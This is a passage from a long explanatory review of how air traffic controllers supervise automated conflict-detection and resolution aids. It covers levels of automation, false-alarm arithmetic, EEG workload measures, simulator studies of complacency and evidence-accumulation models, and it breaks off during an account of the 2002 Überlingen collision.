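# Human supervision of automated advice in air traffic control: fault diagnosis, workload and ecological interface design

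## Supervising automated advice: the controller's task and how it is measured

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and keeps traffic moving. For most of its history, controllers worked out which aircraft were going to get too close to each other and how to prevent it. Software now does part of that work, and some systems also propose a solution, such as turning one aircraft ten degrees to the right. A controller who receives such a proposal must judge whether it is good while still managing the traffic. Researchers study this supervision mostly in simulators, using measures that range from presses of the "accept" button to the electrical activity of the brain.

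### The controller's task

En-route controllers, also known as area controllers, handle flights during the climb, the cruise and the first part of the descent. Their airspace is divided into sectors, and two people usually run each one. The executive controller talks to the pilots and gives instructions, while the planner coordinates with neighbouring sectors and prepares the traffic. *The Area Controller*, an article in the online aviation-safety reference SKYbrary, describes the routine as a loop of scanning, planning and acting. The controller looks at each aircraft for a second or two and tries not to leave any unattended for more than a minute. Phone calls and radio messages constantly interrupt the scan.

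Controllers scan mainly to find conflicts, which are predictions that two aircraft will come closer to each other than the rules allow if nothing changes. The usual en-route minimum is 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) sideways or 1,000 feet (about 300 m) vertically, and a pair needs only one of the two to be safe. According to Airservices Australia's *separation standards*, the sideways minimum falls to 3 nautical miles in the busy areas around airports, and the vertical minimum doubles above 29,000 feet unless special rules for reduced separation apply.

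SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* gives an example of the reasoning. One aircraft is flying at 400 knots, 100 nautical miles from the point where its path crosses another's, so it will arrive in 15 minutes. The other aircraft is at the same level and 20 miles further back, but 60 knots faster. It gains a mile every minute and will be only 5 miles behind when the first one reaches the crossing. Because it keeps gaining after that, the distance will drop below the minimum and the controller has to intervene.

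Controllers do not do this calculation for every pair of aircraft. De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, watched two controllers for two hours each at the Maastricht centre, which directs high-altitude flights over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. They describe a process of elimination in which controllers compare flight levels first, then directions, and consider speed only when a pair still looks doubtful, because speed takes more effort to process. Climbing and descending aircraft are harder to assess because their ground speed changes with height and wind, and they pass through levels that other aircraft occupy. Two controllers are a thin basis for a general model, although de Rooij and colleagues also drew on earlier literature and on a Maastricht specialist among the authors.

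### From showing data to proposing solutions

The first computers in control rooms dealt with data. Before them, controllers or their assistants wrote the details of each flight on paper strips. For a time after radar arrived, a controller might identify an aircraft by asking its pilot to turn and watching which blip turned. The US National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) describes how software took over gathering, smoothing and labelling data, and how conflict alerts followed. Alerts of that period changed how two aircraft looked on the screen when the computer predicted that they would come too close, but did not recommend any action.

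Warnings have since come to cover a longer period. SKYbrary's *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)* compares three kinds. Short-term conflict alert looks one or two minutes ahead and is a last safety net. The tactical controller tool looks up to five or eight minutes ahead and helps the executive controller check whether an instruction will work. Medium-term conflict detection looks 20 minutes ahead or more and supports the planner. Even a plain warning requires judgement. Under the procedure in SKYbrary's *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)*, a planner who receives one may ignore it because the conflict will resolve itself, change the conditions under which an aircraft enters or leaves the sector, or leave the matter to the executive controller.

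Some versions of the tactical tool also issue an advisory, a specific action such as the ten-degree turn. The controller then has to check whether the conflict is real, as with a warning, but also whether the turn solves it, whether it creates a new conflict, and whether it suits everything else going on in the sector.

Some AI in air traffic control helps plan traffic rather than advising controllers on individual turns. On 21 September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began limited use of one such system, SMART, around Washington, D.C. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART combines about 200 streams of data to predict congestion hours or days ahead, and that agency staff must review its recommendations. By November the FAA had taken its AI-powered system nationwide, according to *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*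 (Broderick, 2026). The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* fact sheet describes SMART as a planning layer and leaves controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart. A poor recommendation from such a system is a nuisance that staff have hours to discover, whereas controllers have only minutes to discover a poor turn.

### One turn at different levels of automation

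The effect of a wrong advisory depends on what happens to it if nobody objects. The usual measure is a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) applies to decisions. The example below applies the scale to the ten-degree turn, using an invented figure of 30 seconds.

| Level | What the software does | What remains for the controller |
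|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Find a solution and give the instruction |
| 2–3 | Lists all the possible actions, or a few of them | Choose one |
| 4 | Proposes the ten-degree turn | Use the proposal or ignore it |
| 5 | Proposes the turn and sends it to the aircraft after approval | Approve or reject |
| 6 | Proposes the turn and sends it after 30 seconds unless the controller refuses | Refuse in time, or let it go |
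| 7 | Sends the turn, then informs the controller | Repair the result if it was wrong |
| 8–10 | Sends the turn and informs the controller on request, at the software's discretion, or never | No part in the decision |

De Rooij and colleagues call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception. At level 5 the system carries out a proposal only if the controller approves it, whereas at level 6 it goes ahead unless the controller objects. If a proposed turn is wrong and the controller is on the phone to the next sector and doesn't respond, the aircraft flies straight on under management by consent, leaving the original conflict to be solved, but makes the wrong turn under management by exception. For this reason, among others, de Rooij and colleagues would use consent whenever a proposal affects a flight that the human is directing.

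In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods traced management by exception to Frederick Taylor, who in 1911 wanted factory managers to see only summaries with the exceptions already marked. Dekker and Woods used the term more widely than level 6. They studied a proposed system in which pilots would choose their own routes and maintain their own separation, and the controller would step in only when that went wrong. Working controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers had to resolve invented incidents together, including a radio failure and a loss of cabin pressure. Stepping in early was hard for the controllers to justify, since the others might still solve the problem, and it added to the controllers' work. Stepping in late meant taking over a situation that was already getting worse. Computer flags did not remove the difficulty, because any fixed threshold tends to trigger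 either too early or too late. A veto with a deadline poses the same problem on a smaller scale, because the controller has to decide before the evidence is complete.

The National Research Council drew a sensible rule from the scale: the more uncertain and risky an action's consequences, the lower its level of automation should be. Passing a flight to the next sector is more predictable than instructing a turn, which the pilot may be unable to make or may get wrong. European planners nevertheless intend to move to much higher levels of automation. Their plan is the *Automation roadmap* of the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the partnership that runs Europe's air traffic research, and it has its own four-step numbering. By 2035 the human should be a "director" who evaluates and improves the software's best solution and has the final say. By 2045, in certain phases of flight, the human should be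 a "safeguarder" who watches over a fully autonomous system.

### What can be wrong, and what the controller can do about it

Advice can be wrong in several ways, and they call for different checks.

- **Wrong input data.** The calculation is correct but one aircraft is not where the computer places it, or the controller has given a new instruction and not entered it. Such a fault can be quiet. The National Research Council recalls a cruise ship that ran aground off Nantucket after its satellite navigation failed without any alarm and slowly took it off course, while the crew did not look at other sources of position.
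- **A missed conflict.** The software proposes nothing because it sees no problem. Tools that rely only on surveillance data are unreliable for climbing and descending aircraft, SKYbrary warns, because ground speed may change by more than 100 knots.
- **An unsafe solution.** The turn takes the aircraft clear of one neighbour and into the path of another.
- **A safe solution that ignores something the controller knows.** The turn keeps everyone apart but points the aircraft at a storm that its pilot has just asked to avoid. What the software lacks here is a function, or a piece of information, that would have ruled the turn out.

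The storm case is the ambiguous one, because two competent controllers may disagree about whether the advice was wrong. The SESAR Joint Undertaking treats it as a normal reason to override automation, because the controller has an operational understanding that the automation lacks. An experimenter who wants unambiguous correct answers will tend to avoid this case and plant an unsafe turn or a false position instead.

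Saying that a controller "caught the fault" can refer to detection, diagnosis or response. Detection is noticing that something is wrong. Diagnosis is identifying which aircraft, sensor or calculation is at fault, and how. Response is acting on the fault. In everyday work, when the system warns that an aircraft is deviating from its instruction, the problem has been detected but the controller still has to diagnose it. SKYbrary notes that the cause may simply be that the controller has not updated the aircraft's label.

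A controller might see at once that the ten-degree turn leads towards a third aircraft and refuse it, without knowing whether the software has misplaced that aircraft or miscalculated the turn. The traffic is safe for now, but the next advisory may rely on the same false position. Another controller might refuse the turn only because they prefer changing levels. They have responded without detecting a fault, but a log of button presses would look the same as if they had detected one. A controller may also know what is wrong but fail to act on it because the veto time ran out during a radio call. Diagnosis can even come first, when a technician reports a faulty sensor before any strange advice has appeared.

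Dekker and Woods describe a real case of noticing without acting. In steel plants in the 1970s, supervisors of newly automated processes could not tell how their own intervention would interfere with the automatic correction, and they frequently let anomalies escalate. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a person overseeing a system can intervene only if they understand enough to see that action is needed and have enough control to carry it out.

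Diagnosis is often the hardest of the three. Intermittent faults disappear before anyone can confirm an explanation, and two independent faults at once produce symptoms that fit no single cause. The National Research Council adds that double failures are so rare that operators do not expect them and are therefore less likely to think of the right explanation.

### Hits, misses and rare faults

Researchers score detection using terms from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. When the task is to judge advice, a hit is a wrong advisory that the controller rejects, a miss is a wrong advisory that the controller accepts, and a false alarm is a sound advisory that the controller rejects. The same terms apply to warning software, where a false alarm is an alert issued when there is no real conflict. The hit rate is the share of wrong advisories that the controller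 rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound advisories that the controller rejects. Neither rate gives the chance that a particular rejection was justified.

That chance depends on how rare faults are. Take invented but not absurd numbers: 1 advisory in 200 is wrong, and the controller rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Out of 20,000 advisories, 100 are wrong, and the controller rejects 80 of them. The other 19,900 are sound, and the controller rejects 995 of those. There are 1,075 rejections in all, and only 80 of them, about 7%, concern advice that was really wrong. As a formula:

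$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{0.80 \times 0.005}{0.80 \times 0.005 + 0.05 \times 0.995} \approx 0.07$$

Detecting more of the faults would barely increase the share of rejected advisories that are actually wrong. If a controller rejected every wrong advisory, that share would rise only to 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1%, with the hit rate still at 80%, would raise it to 29%. A control centre that investigated every rejection as a possible software fault would therefore spend most of that time on correct advice, and controllers would learn from experience that their doubts about the advice are usually mistaken.

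The arithmetic also affects how to interpret simulator studies. Experimenters cannot wait through thousands of sound advisories, so they plant faults much more often than any centre would tolerate in service. If one advisory in four were wrong, the same controller, still rejecting 80% of wrong advisories and 5% of sound ones, would be right in 84% of rejections.

Warning systems have the same problem. The National Research Council reports a calculation in which an alarm detects 999 of every 1,000 dangerous situations and goes off in 5.9% of harmless ones. If danger is present one time in a thousand, only 1 alarm in 59 is true. People who regularly hear such an alarm may start to ignore it.

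The 80% in the example is also too optimistic, because it stays fixed as faults become rarer. When events are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, so they miss more of them or notice them later. In experiments in 1993, the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitoring highly and consistently reliable automation detected its failures less well than when they did the task by hand, especially when they had other tasks to do, as en-route controllers always do. Better software therefore produces fewer faults, but controllers may well catch a smaller share of them. In the extreme case, the supervisor is out of the loop, meaning they no longer follow the traffic well enough to take over.

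### Skill, rule and knowledge

Whether a controller catches a fault also depends on the kind of thinking the situation requires. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished three levels of control. These levels appear in both brain studies of controllers and the design of ecological interfaces, which are displays that make the limits of safe action visible.

Skill-based behaviour is practised and largely automatic. A controller glances at two labels, sees flight levels 350 and 370, and moves on. In rule-based behaviour, the controller recognises a familiar situation and applies a known remedy. For example, a pilot wants to climb through the level of another aircraft, and the two paths will diverge after a certain point. The controller clears the climbing aircraft to 1,000 feet below the other and lets it continue once they are apart. Knowledge-based behaviour is needed when no known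 remedy fits. The controller then has to reason from an understanding of how aircraft, wind, radar and software work, which is slow and takes effort. De Rooij and colleagues note that en-route controllers say few situations require it, even when traffic is unusual.

The level depends on how a person handles a situation, not on the situation itself. A trainee may have to reason through a crossing that a veteran solves by habit. The same mark on the screen can also be used at different levels. A controller applying a rule treats a conflict warning as a cue to start the usual procedure, while one who suspects the software treats it as evidence about what the computer calculated and how.

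A controller can accept a plausible turn advised by the automation after a glance, perhaps by applying a familiar rule. Finding out that the turn is wrong because one aircraft's reported position is several miles off requires knowledge-based reasoning, and the routine provides no cue that it is needed. Ecological design tries to ease that reasoning by showing the relations between aircraft on the display, so the controller doesn't have to reconstruct them mentally.

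### What brain recordings measure

Workload is the mental effort a task takes. Researchers estimate it by asking people to rate it, by watching their performance, or by recording signals from the body. The brain signal in most of the controller studies is the electroencephalogram, or EEG. Electrodes on the scalp pick up voltage differences, typically tens of millionths of a volt, that arise when many nerve cells near the surface of the brain are active in synchrony. EEG tracks changes in this activity within milliseconds but locates them poorly, because the skull blurs the signal. Eye blinks and tense muscles also produce voltages, which analysts have to remove.

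The raw trace mixes faster and slower waves. A mathematical procedure, usually a Fourier transform, separates them by frequency, and the strength of the signal within a band of frequencies is the power of that band. Power in the theta band, roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second, tends to rise over the front of the head when people hold more in mind or concentrate harder. Power in the alpha band, roughly 8 to 12 cycles per second, is strong over the parietal region, towards the back of the head, when people rest with their eyes closed, and tends to fall when they attend to something they see.

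Since the two move in opposite directions as a visual task gets harder, a common index divides one by the other:

$$\text{workload index} = \frac{\text{frontal theta power}}{\text{parietal alpha power}}$$

If theta rises from 6 to 9 units while alpha falls from 10 to 6, the index goes from 0.6 to 1.5. The absolute value means little because people's resting rhythms differ a good deal, so researchers usually compare each person with their own baseline. Doubling theta also changes the index by the same amount as halving alpha, though the brain may be doing something different in each case. Drowsiness complicates the index further because it too can raise theta.

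Even a clean reading shows how much effort the controller is making but not why. If the index jumps just after a wrong advisory appears, the controller may have noticed the fault, but may equally be struggling to understand an ordinary proposal or trying to remember a pilot's request while reading the screen. A flat index is no easier to interpret, because the controller may have seen the error at a glance or never seen it. If faults are rare and effort often rises for other reasons, most jumps will have nothing to do with a fault. To find out whether a controller noticed the fault, the experimenter has to ask them what was wrong or set a task that only someone who knew could get right.

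## Conflict-detection aids that miss a conflict: simulator experiments

A conflict that the software fails to report is a good test of whether a controller is still following the traffic. There is no alert, so a controller who reports the conflict must have found it on the radar picture. Psychologists have run versions of this test, which measures detection but not diagnosis, with working controllers and with students. They have usually found that people with an aid do worse on the cases it gets wrong than people without one.

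### Working controllers and an unreliable aid

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in simulated Free Flight. Free Flight resembles the arrangement that Dekker and Woods studied. Pilots keep their own separation, and the controller steps in only when that fails. The controller therefore gives fewer instructions and has less reason to know where each aircraft is going, which makes a conflict-detection aid attractive but also makes its failures dangerous.

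When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better with it and their workload fell. In a further experiment, Metzger and Parasuraman made the aid inaccurate, and the controllers detected one particular conflict better without it than with it. The controllers were professionals, so inexperience cannot explain this result. But a single conflict yields very little data per controller, so the experiment is better evidence that an aid can make controllers miss a conflict than of how often this happens.

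Workload may have been lower in the reliable condition because the aid took over work that the controllers no longer needed to do, or because the controllers stopped making checks that they still needed to make. In either case, performance would look good as long as the aid was right.

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, used mixed traffic, in which some aircraft manoeuvred freely and were no longer the controllers' responsibility. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than they did manually, but their performance dropped significantly with an imperfect one. They also felt more confident about working without the aid when it was imperfect than when it was reliable, so they had evidently noticed that something was wrong with it. This general doubt did not keep their performance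 up, although the ratings do not show whether it began before or after the errors.

Rovira and Parasuraman also compared aids that tended to miss conflicts with aids that tended to raise false alarms. Performance was somewhat worse with the aids that missed conflicts, but the difference was only a marginal trend. A plausible reason is that controllers using a miss-prone aid have to keep checking the radar picture when no alarm has gone off, rather than in response to an alarm, and other work easily crowds out this checking. False alarms can still do harm in live systems, where controllers can learn from them to ignore alerts.

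### Fewer looks at the radar picture

The usual explanation for the missed conflicts is automation complacency. Someone whose aid has been working well checks the underlying data less often, and so is less likely to notice what the aid misses. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded, in line with Parasuraman's experiments of 1993, that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. This account attributes complacency to how people divide their attention, not to laziness. For example, a controller stops scanning to take a call from the next sector, and a dependable aid makes it seem safe to do so.

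If complacency explains the missed conflicts, controllers should look at the relevant aircraft less often when an aid is running, especially those who go on to miss the conflict. Rovira and Parasuraman recorded eye movements and found no difference in how controllers looked at the freely manoeuvring aircraft. This is evidence against a general withdrawal of attention from the radar picture. It is a weak test of complacency, though, because the controllers were not responsible for those aircraft, and checking matters most for the aircraft they were responsible for. Eye tracking also can't show whether a controller who looks at two labels compares them.

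Another way to test the explanation is to change what guides people's attention and see whether detection changes too. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, with 192 adults in a simulator at the University of Western Australia. One kind of automation highlighted conflicts and near misses but left participants to resolve the conflicts, and another kind resolved conflicts itself. Each participant had one kind or both, and the automation failed once.

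| Automation provided | What failed | Share of participants who missed the failure, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | (basis of comparison) |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 percentage points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |

When the highlighting kept working, participants also noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those who had no highlighting. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 48 people, so the 8-point difference amounts to about four people and the 42-point difference to about twenty, which makes the larger difference the stronger evidence. Bowden and colleagues conclude that people relied too much on the highlighting to direct their attention, and many did not find a pair of aircraft that it left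 out.

That supports the complacency account, but it complicates a common rule of thumb that more automation makes supervision worse. In a study that fits the rule, Sethumadhavan trained 72 people on a simple simulator with four levels of automation, and those with more automation were less able to detect collisions after the system failed (General Aviation News, 2009). In the Australian experiment, however, the people with the less ambitious aid did worst. A likely reason is that highlighting takes over the search for conflicts, so people stop searching and don't find the one it misses. Participants who had only the resolving automation had no highlights to wait for. One failure may also have been easier to see than the other, which would account for some of the gap.

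Much of this work relies on students. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, another simulator study at the same university, recruited 204 undergraduates with an average age of 21. Students lack the scanning routine that controllers develop over years on the job, so the size of such effects may be different for controllers, but the controllers in Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment erred in the same direction.

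### When checking less makes sense

A controller can miss a conflict without having relied on the aid too much. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021), in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, point out that always following an aid can be the best policy for someone who is right less often than the aid. That person will still sometimes accept wrong advice. A researcher who calls this behaviour an error has to say how often the person should have checked the advice.

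Suppose, using invented figures, that a full search of the sector takes 20 seconds and that one search in 500 finds a conflict the aid has missed. The controller then searches for 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours, for each conflict found. This leaves less time for radio calls, coordination and planning, and neglecting these can also cause conflicts. But three hours of searching is worthwhile if it prevents a collision. How much a controller should check therefore depends on how often the aid misses a conflict and how likely a pilot or a last-minute alert is to catch what the controller does not. Controllers know neither figure, and after months without a visible miss they can infer only that misses are rare.

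The calculation also leaves out the other reasons controllers scan, which are to keep track of pilots' requests, climbs in progress and aircraft that are not following their instructions. A controller who scans less because the aid finds the conflicts therefore loses some of this information as well as a second check for conflicts.

Several researchers have tried to work out how good an aid must be before people do better with it than without it. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a report for the FAA, combined 12 studies of imperfect automation and put the break-even point at 65% correct, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%. An earlier, less formal analysis by Wickens and Dixon reached a similar figure, but it included only studies whose participants had met the automation's errors in training or at least knew that it made some. A threshold based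 on such studies is of little use for predicting what happens when a user sees an aid fail for the first time.

"Percent correct" is an unreliable measure because most pairs of aircraft never come near each other, and an aid is correct every time it gives no alert for them. If an aid flags 10 of 1,000 pairs, is right about 4 and misses no conflicts, it is correct in 99.4% of all cases, but only 40% of its alerts are valid. Rein and colleagues had this problem with the Conflict Probe, an American tool that predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. It scored above the upper end of their confidence interval when they gave it credit for every correct non-alert, and below the lower end when they gave it none.

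People can also rely on aids too little. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research suggested that people adjust their standard of evidence in the direction of the aid's verdict, but by less than would be best. Someone can therefore use an aid too little on average and still make a mistake when it fails. Checking a reliable aid less is often a sensible use of a busy controller's time, but it becomes a problem for a control centre that counts on the controller to catch what the aid misses.

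### Wrong advice about two aircraft in plain view

Wrong advice also misleads people who are looking straight at the aircraft, so reduced checking cannot be the whole explanation. Strickland and colleagues removed the need to search by showing only two aircraft, both at 37,000 feet and flying straight paths that crossed at right angles. Participants had eight seconds to decide whether the two would conflict. In half the blocks of trials, the word "CONFLICT" or "NON-CONF" appeared beneath each aircraft's label as advice.

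The analysis covers 24 psychology students and community volunteers, with an average age of 22, and no professional controllers. Each participant judged 2,400 pairs of aircraft over two days, and this volume of data partly makes up for their lack of expertise. The pairs were clear-cut, because conflicting aircraft would pass within 1.5 nautical miles of each other and the others would stay at least 8.5 miles apart. No pair would pass at around 5 miles, the minimum separation the rule allows.

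The advice was wrong once in every ten pairs, equally often for conflicts and non-conflicts. The participants knew that it was imperfect and received feedback after every mistake. Accepting wrong advice reduced their bonus far more than rejecting good advice did. The experimenters chose the failures at random, so there was no faulty sensor or calculation to diagnose, unlike in a later experiment at Delft that planted a false aircraft position. The table gives average accuracy and the average time taken to reach a correct answer.

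| Pairs | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Those on which the aid was right | 89% correct, 2.03 seconds | 94% correct, 2.08 seconds |
| Those on which the aid was wrong | 89% correct, 2.02 seconds | 73% correct, 2.48 seconds |

Participants still overruled the aid on most of the pairs it got wrong, so they were not simply copying it. But their error rate on those pairs rose from 11% to 27%. Averaged over all the pairs, they were right about 92% of the time with advice and 89% without. Good advice added 5 percentage points and wrong advice took away 16, so if those effects stayed constant, an aid with reliability $r$ would break even where

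$$5r = 16(1-r), \qquad r \approx 0.76.$$

That is somewhat above the 65% that Rein and colleagues estimated.

The aid was wrong on 10% of pairs and unaided people on 11%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 1.1%. When people could see the aid's advice, both were wrong on 2.7%. A safety assessment that treated the human as an independent backup and multiplied the two error rates would therefore underestimate how often both are wrong by a factor of about two and a half.

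The people who gained most from good advice also tended to lose most from wrong advice (correlation 0.79). Taking advice seriously produced both effects. Training people to resist wrong advice might therefore reduce the benefit they get from good advice, unless it also helped them tell the two apart.

### How the advice changes the judgement

Strickland and colleagues explained these results with an evidence-accumulation model. The model treats a decision as a race between two running totals, one for "conflict" and one for "no conflict". As the person takes in the aircraft's speeds and distances, both totals grow, usually at different rates. Whichever total first reaches its threshold, the amount of evidence needed for a decision, determines the answer. The time for each total to get there is

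$$t = t_0 + \frac{b-s}{v},$$

where $b$ is the threshold, $s$ the starting amount, $v$ the rate of growth, and $t_0$ the time needed to take in the display and press a key. The starting amounts and the rates vary at random from one decision to the next. That is how the model produces errors: now and then the wrong total starts high or grows unusually fast, and wins.

Advice could affect such a race in three ways. It could lower a threshold, so that the person needs less evidence to give an answer. It could make evidence for the recommended answer accumulate faster, which Strickland and colleagues call excitation. Or it could make evidence for the opposite answer accumulate more slowly, which they call inhibition.

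Excitation is riskier than inhibition because advice that adds to the total for an answer can eventually bring that total to the threshold by itself, without any evidence from the aircraft. The person would then have answered without judging the traffic. Inhibiting "no conflict" does not produce the answer "conflict" unless something in the traffic supports it.

The invented numbers below illustrate the effect of inhibition when two aircraft really are in conflict. Both totals start at zero and must reach 100 units. The advice subtracts 15 units per second from the total for the answer it opposes, and the example omits $t_0$.

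| Advice | "Conflict" total | "No conflict" total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 units per second, reaches 100 in 2.0 seconds | 30 units per second, 3.3 seconds | "Conflict" after 2.0 seconds |
| "Conflict" (right) | 50 units per second, 2.0 seconds | 15 units per second, 6.7 seconds | "Conflict" after 2.0 seconds |
| "No conflict" (wrong) | 35 units per second, 2.9 seconds | 30 units per second, 3.3 seconds | "Conflict" after 2.9 seconds |

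Correct advice increases the correct answer's lead without making it faster, while wrong advice slows the correct answer and leaves it only just ahead. If the "conflict" total happens to grow 10 units per second more slowly than usual, it still finishes first without advice, in 2.5 seconds. With wrong advice it takes 4 seconds, and "no conflict" finishes first. Inhibition therefore predicts that correct advice will improve accuracy without speeding people up, and that wrong advice will cause errors and slow down correct answers. The participants' results had this pattern.

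When Strickland and colleagues fitted the model to the data, they found some excitation but much stronger inhibition. Their estimates of inhibition were roughly 10 to 13 standard deviations from zero, compared with 2 to 3 for excitation. In simulations with the fitted model, inhibition accounted for most of the benefit of good advice and most of the harm from wrong advice. The advice condition had little effect on thresholds. They were slightly higher without advice in the second session, but the difference was too small to matter much for performance.

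The threshold result bears on the older idea, discussed in *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, that an aid shifts a person's standard of evidence. In a race model, this shift would appear as a lower threshold for the recommended answer. Strickland and colleagues also tested a version of the model based on a reviewer's similar suggestion, that people might read the advice first and begin the race with one total already ahead, and found no support for it. In their task, at least, the advice influenced how people weighed the evidence while they were looking at it.

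### Advice from a more reliable aid

The aid in that experiment was about as accurate as the participants, and the scoring penalised them for trusting it too much, both of which favour caution. Strickland and colleagues suspected that a better aid might influence people's decisions more directly, and a follow-up supported this. *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2023) compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time, again in a conflict-detection task. When the advice was wrong, participants with either aid made more errors than unaided people. The less reliable aid had smaller effects on participants' choices and response times, and they trusted it less.

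Participants mostly treated the 75% aid as an adviser. With the 95% aid, the advice itself added evidence for the recommended answer. This effect, called excitation, had been weak in the earlier experiment. It was stronger in people who trusted the aid more, whereas the earlier experiment had found no significant link between trust and how much participants gained or lost from the advice.

With excitation, wrong advice can produce a quick error. If the wrong advice in the invented example also adds 20 units per second to "no conflict", that total grows at 50 units per second and wins in 2 seconds, as quickly as the correct answer does without advice. The controller then has no hesitation that might have prompted a second look. In both the 2023 experiment and the earlier one, people who correctly overruled the aid still took longer than they did when unaided. An aid in service would need to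 be right far more than 95% of the time. If the trend continues, such an aid would influence controllers even more directly, but neither experiment tested one that accurate.

Controllers also have to remember other tasks while they judge a pair of aircraft, such as passing on a message when a certain flight calls. In *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) combine the account of automated advice with a model of this kind of memory and fit the combined model to experimental data. They note that holding an intention in mind draws capacity away from the main task most often when that task is very demanding, as in simulated conflict detection. In the model, a loss of capacity can appear as a smaller difference between the growth rates of the right and wrong totals. Wrong advice also reduces this difference,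 from 20 units per second to 5 in the example above, so it may be even smaller for a controller who is also trying to remember a pilot's request.

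## Collision alerts in live operations: Überlingen, false alarms and Washington

In the simulator experiments with planted failures, the aid was always running, and the experimenters chose when it would be wrong. In a working control room, technicians may disconnect an aid without the controller realising, and unnecessary warnings may outnumber useful ones. Investigators found the first problem after the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, and the second after the 2025 mid-air collision near Washington, D.C. Both cases involved the short-term conflict alert, the controller's last warning that two aircraft are about to come too close.

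### Why earlier warnings bring more false alarms

Conflict alert software uses an aircraft's recent radar positions to estimate its speed, direction and rate of climb or descent. It then projects the flight a minute or two ahead, usually assuming that these stay the same. If the projected positions of two aircraft are too close both horizontally and vertically, the software warns the controller with a sound, a mark on the screen or both.

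Projections become less accurate the further ahead they reach. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 8 nautical miles a minute. If its true direction differs from the projected one by an angle $\theta$, then after $t$ minutes its distance in miles from the projected path is

$$e = 8t\sin\theta.$$

For an error of 3 degrees, that is about 0.4 miles after one minute, 0.8 after two and 2.1 after five. Software that must not miss any pair passing within 5 miles therefore has to warn about every pair it expects to pass within $5+e$ miles. If passing distances are evenly spread and only one aircraft's direction is uncertain, the share of alerts that are false is $e/(5+e)$, which rises from 8% at one minute to 14% at two and 30% at five. Real projections also contain errors in speed and height, so these figures show only that the share rises as the software looks further ahead.

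Planned manoeuvres also cause false alarms. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute and its pilot has agreed to stop at 35,000 feet, 1,000 feet below a crossing aircraft. Software with no record of that instruction projects the climb past 35,000 feet. If it projects two minutes ahead, it may raise an alert as soon as the aircraft passes 31,000 feet. Shortening the projection to 30 seconds means no alert is raised before 34,000 feet, which leaves less time for a false alarm. However, if the pilot forgets to level off, the controller then gets 30 seconds' warning instead of two minutes.

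Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which means assuming all is well when none sounds. False alarms tend to reduce compliance and misses tend to reduce reliance, but a miss can only make people more cautious if they find out about it.

### Überlingen: a missing alert

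On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154M on a charter flight to Barcelona collided at about 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board. The Zurich control centre was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), describes two conflict alerts at Zurich. The visual alert appeared on the radar screen 120 seconds before two aircraft were due to come within 6.5 nautical miles of each other without enough vertical separation. The audible alert sounded only after the distance had fallen below 6.5 nautical miles.

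Technicians were reorganising the centre's upper sectors that night. Between 21:13 and 21:18 UTC they cut the link between the main radar computer and the controllers' screens, which switched to a backup computer. In this fallback mode, the system no longer matched new radar targets with flight plans automatically, the required horizontal separation rose from 5 to 7 miles, and the visual alert did not work. The main computer kept running, and a separate line still connected it to the loudspeaker for the audible alert. From 21:23 the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were also off.

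The controllers had received very little useful information about any of this. A memorandum of 25 June stated that they would have to work in fallback mode, but not that this would remove the visual alert. Two official instructions covered the new sectors, but not how the work would affect the controllers' equipment. Neither controller on the night shift had read these documents, although the centre required it. BFU considered this relatively unimportant, because reading them would not have revealed what was missing. The supervisor mentioned the work only in general terms, and the system manager's oral briefing did not cover the consequences of disconnecting the main computer. Most of the Zurich controllers the investigators interviewed did not fully know what fallback mode removed, and the centre did not regularly train them in it.

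The controller on duty knew about some of the changes. He remembered the 7-mile minimum, and when he gave the 757 a new transponder code and its callsign disappeared from the radar label, he tried to restore it by hand. The missing conflict alert left no such visible gap, because a working alert also shows nothing for most of the night. The system did not automatically indicate that the visual alert was unavailable, and BFU found that the controller did not know this.

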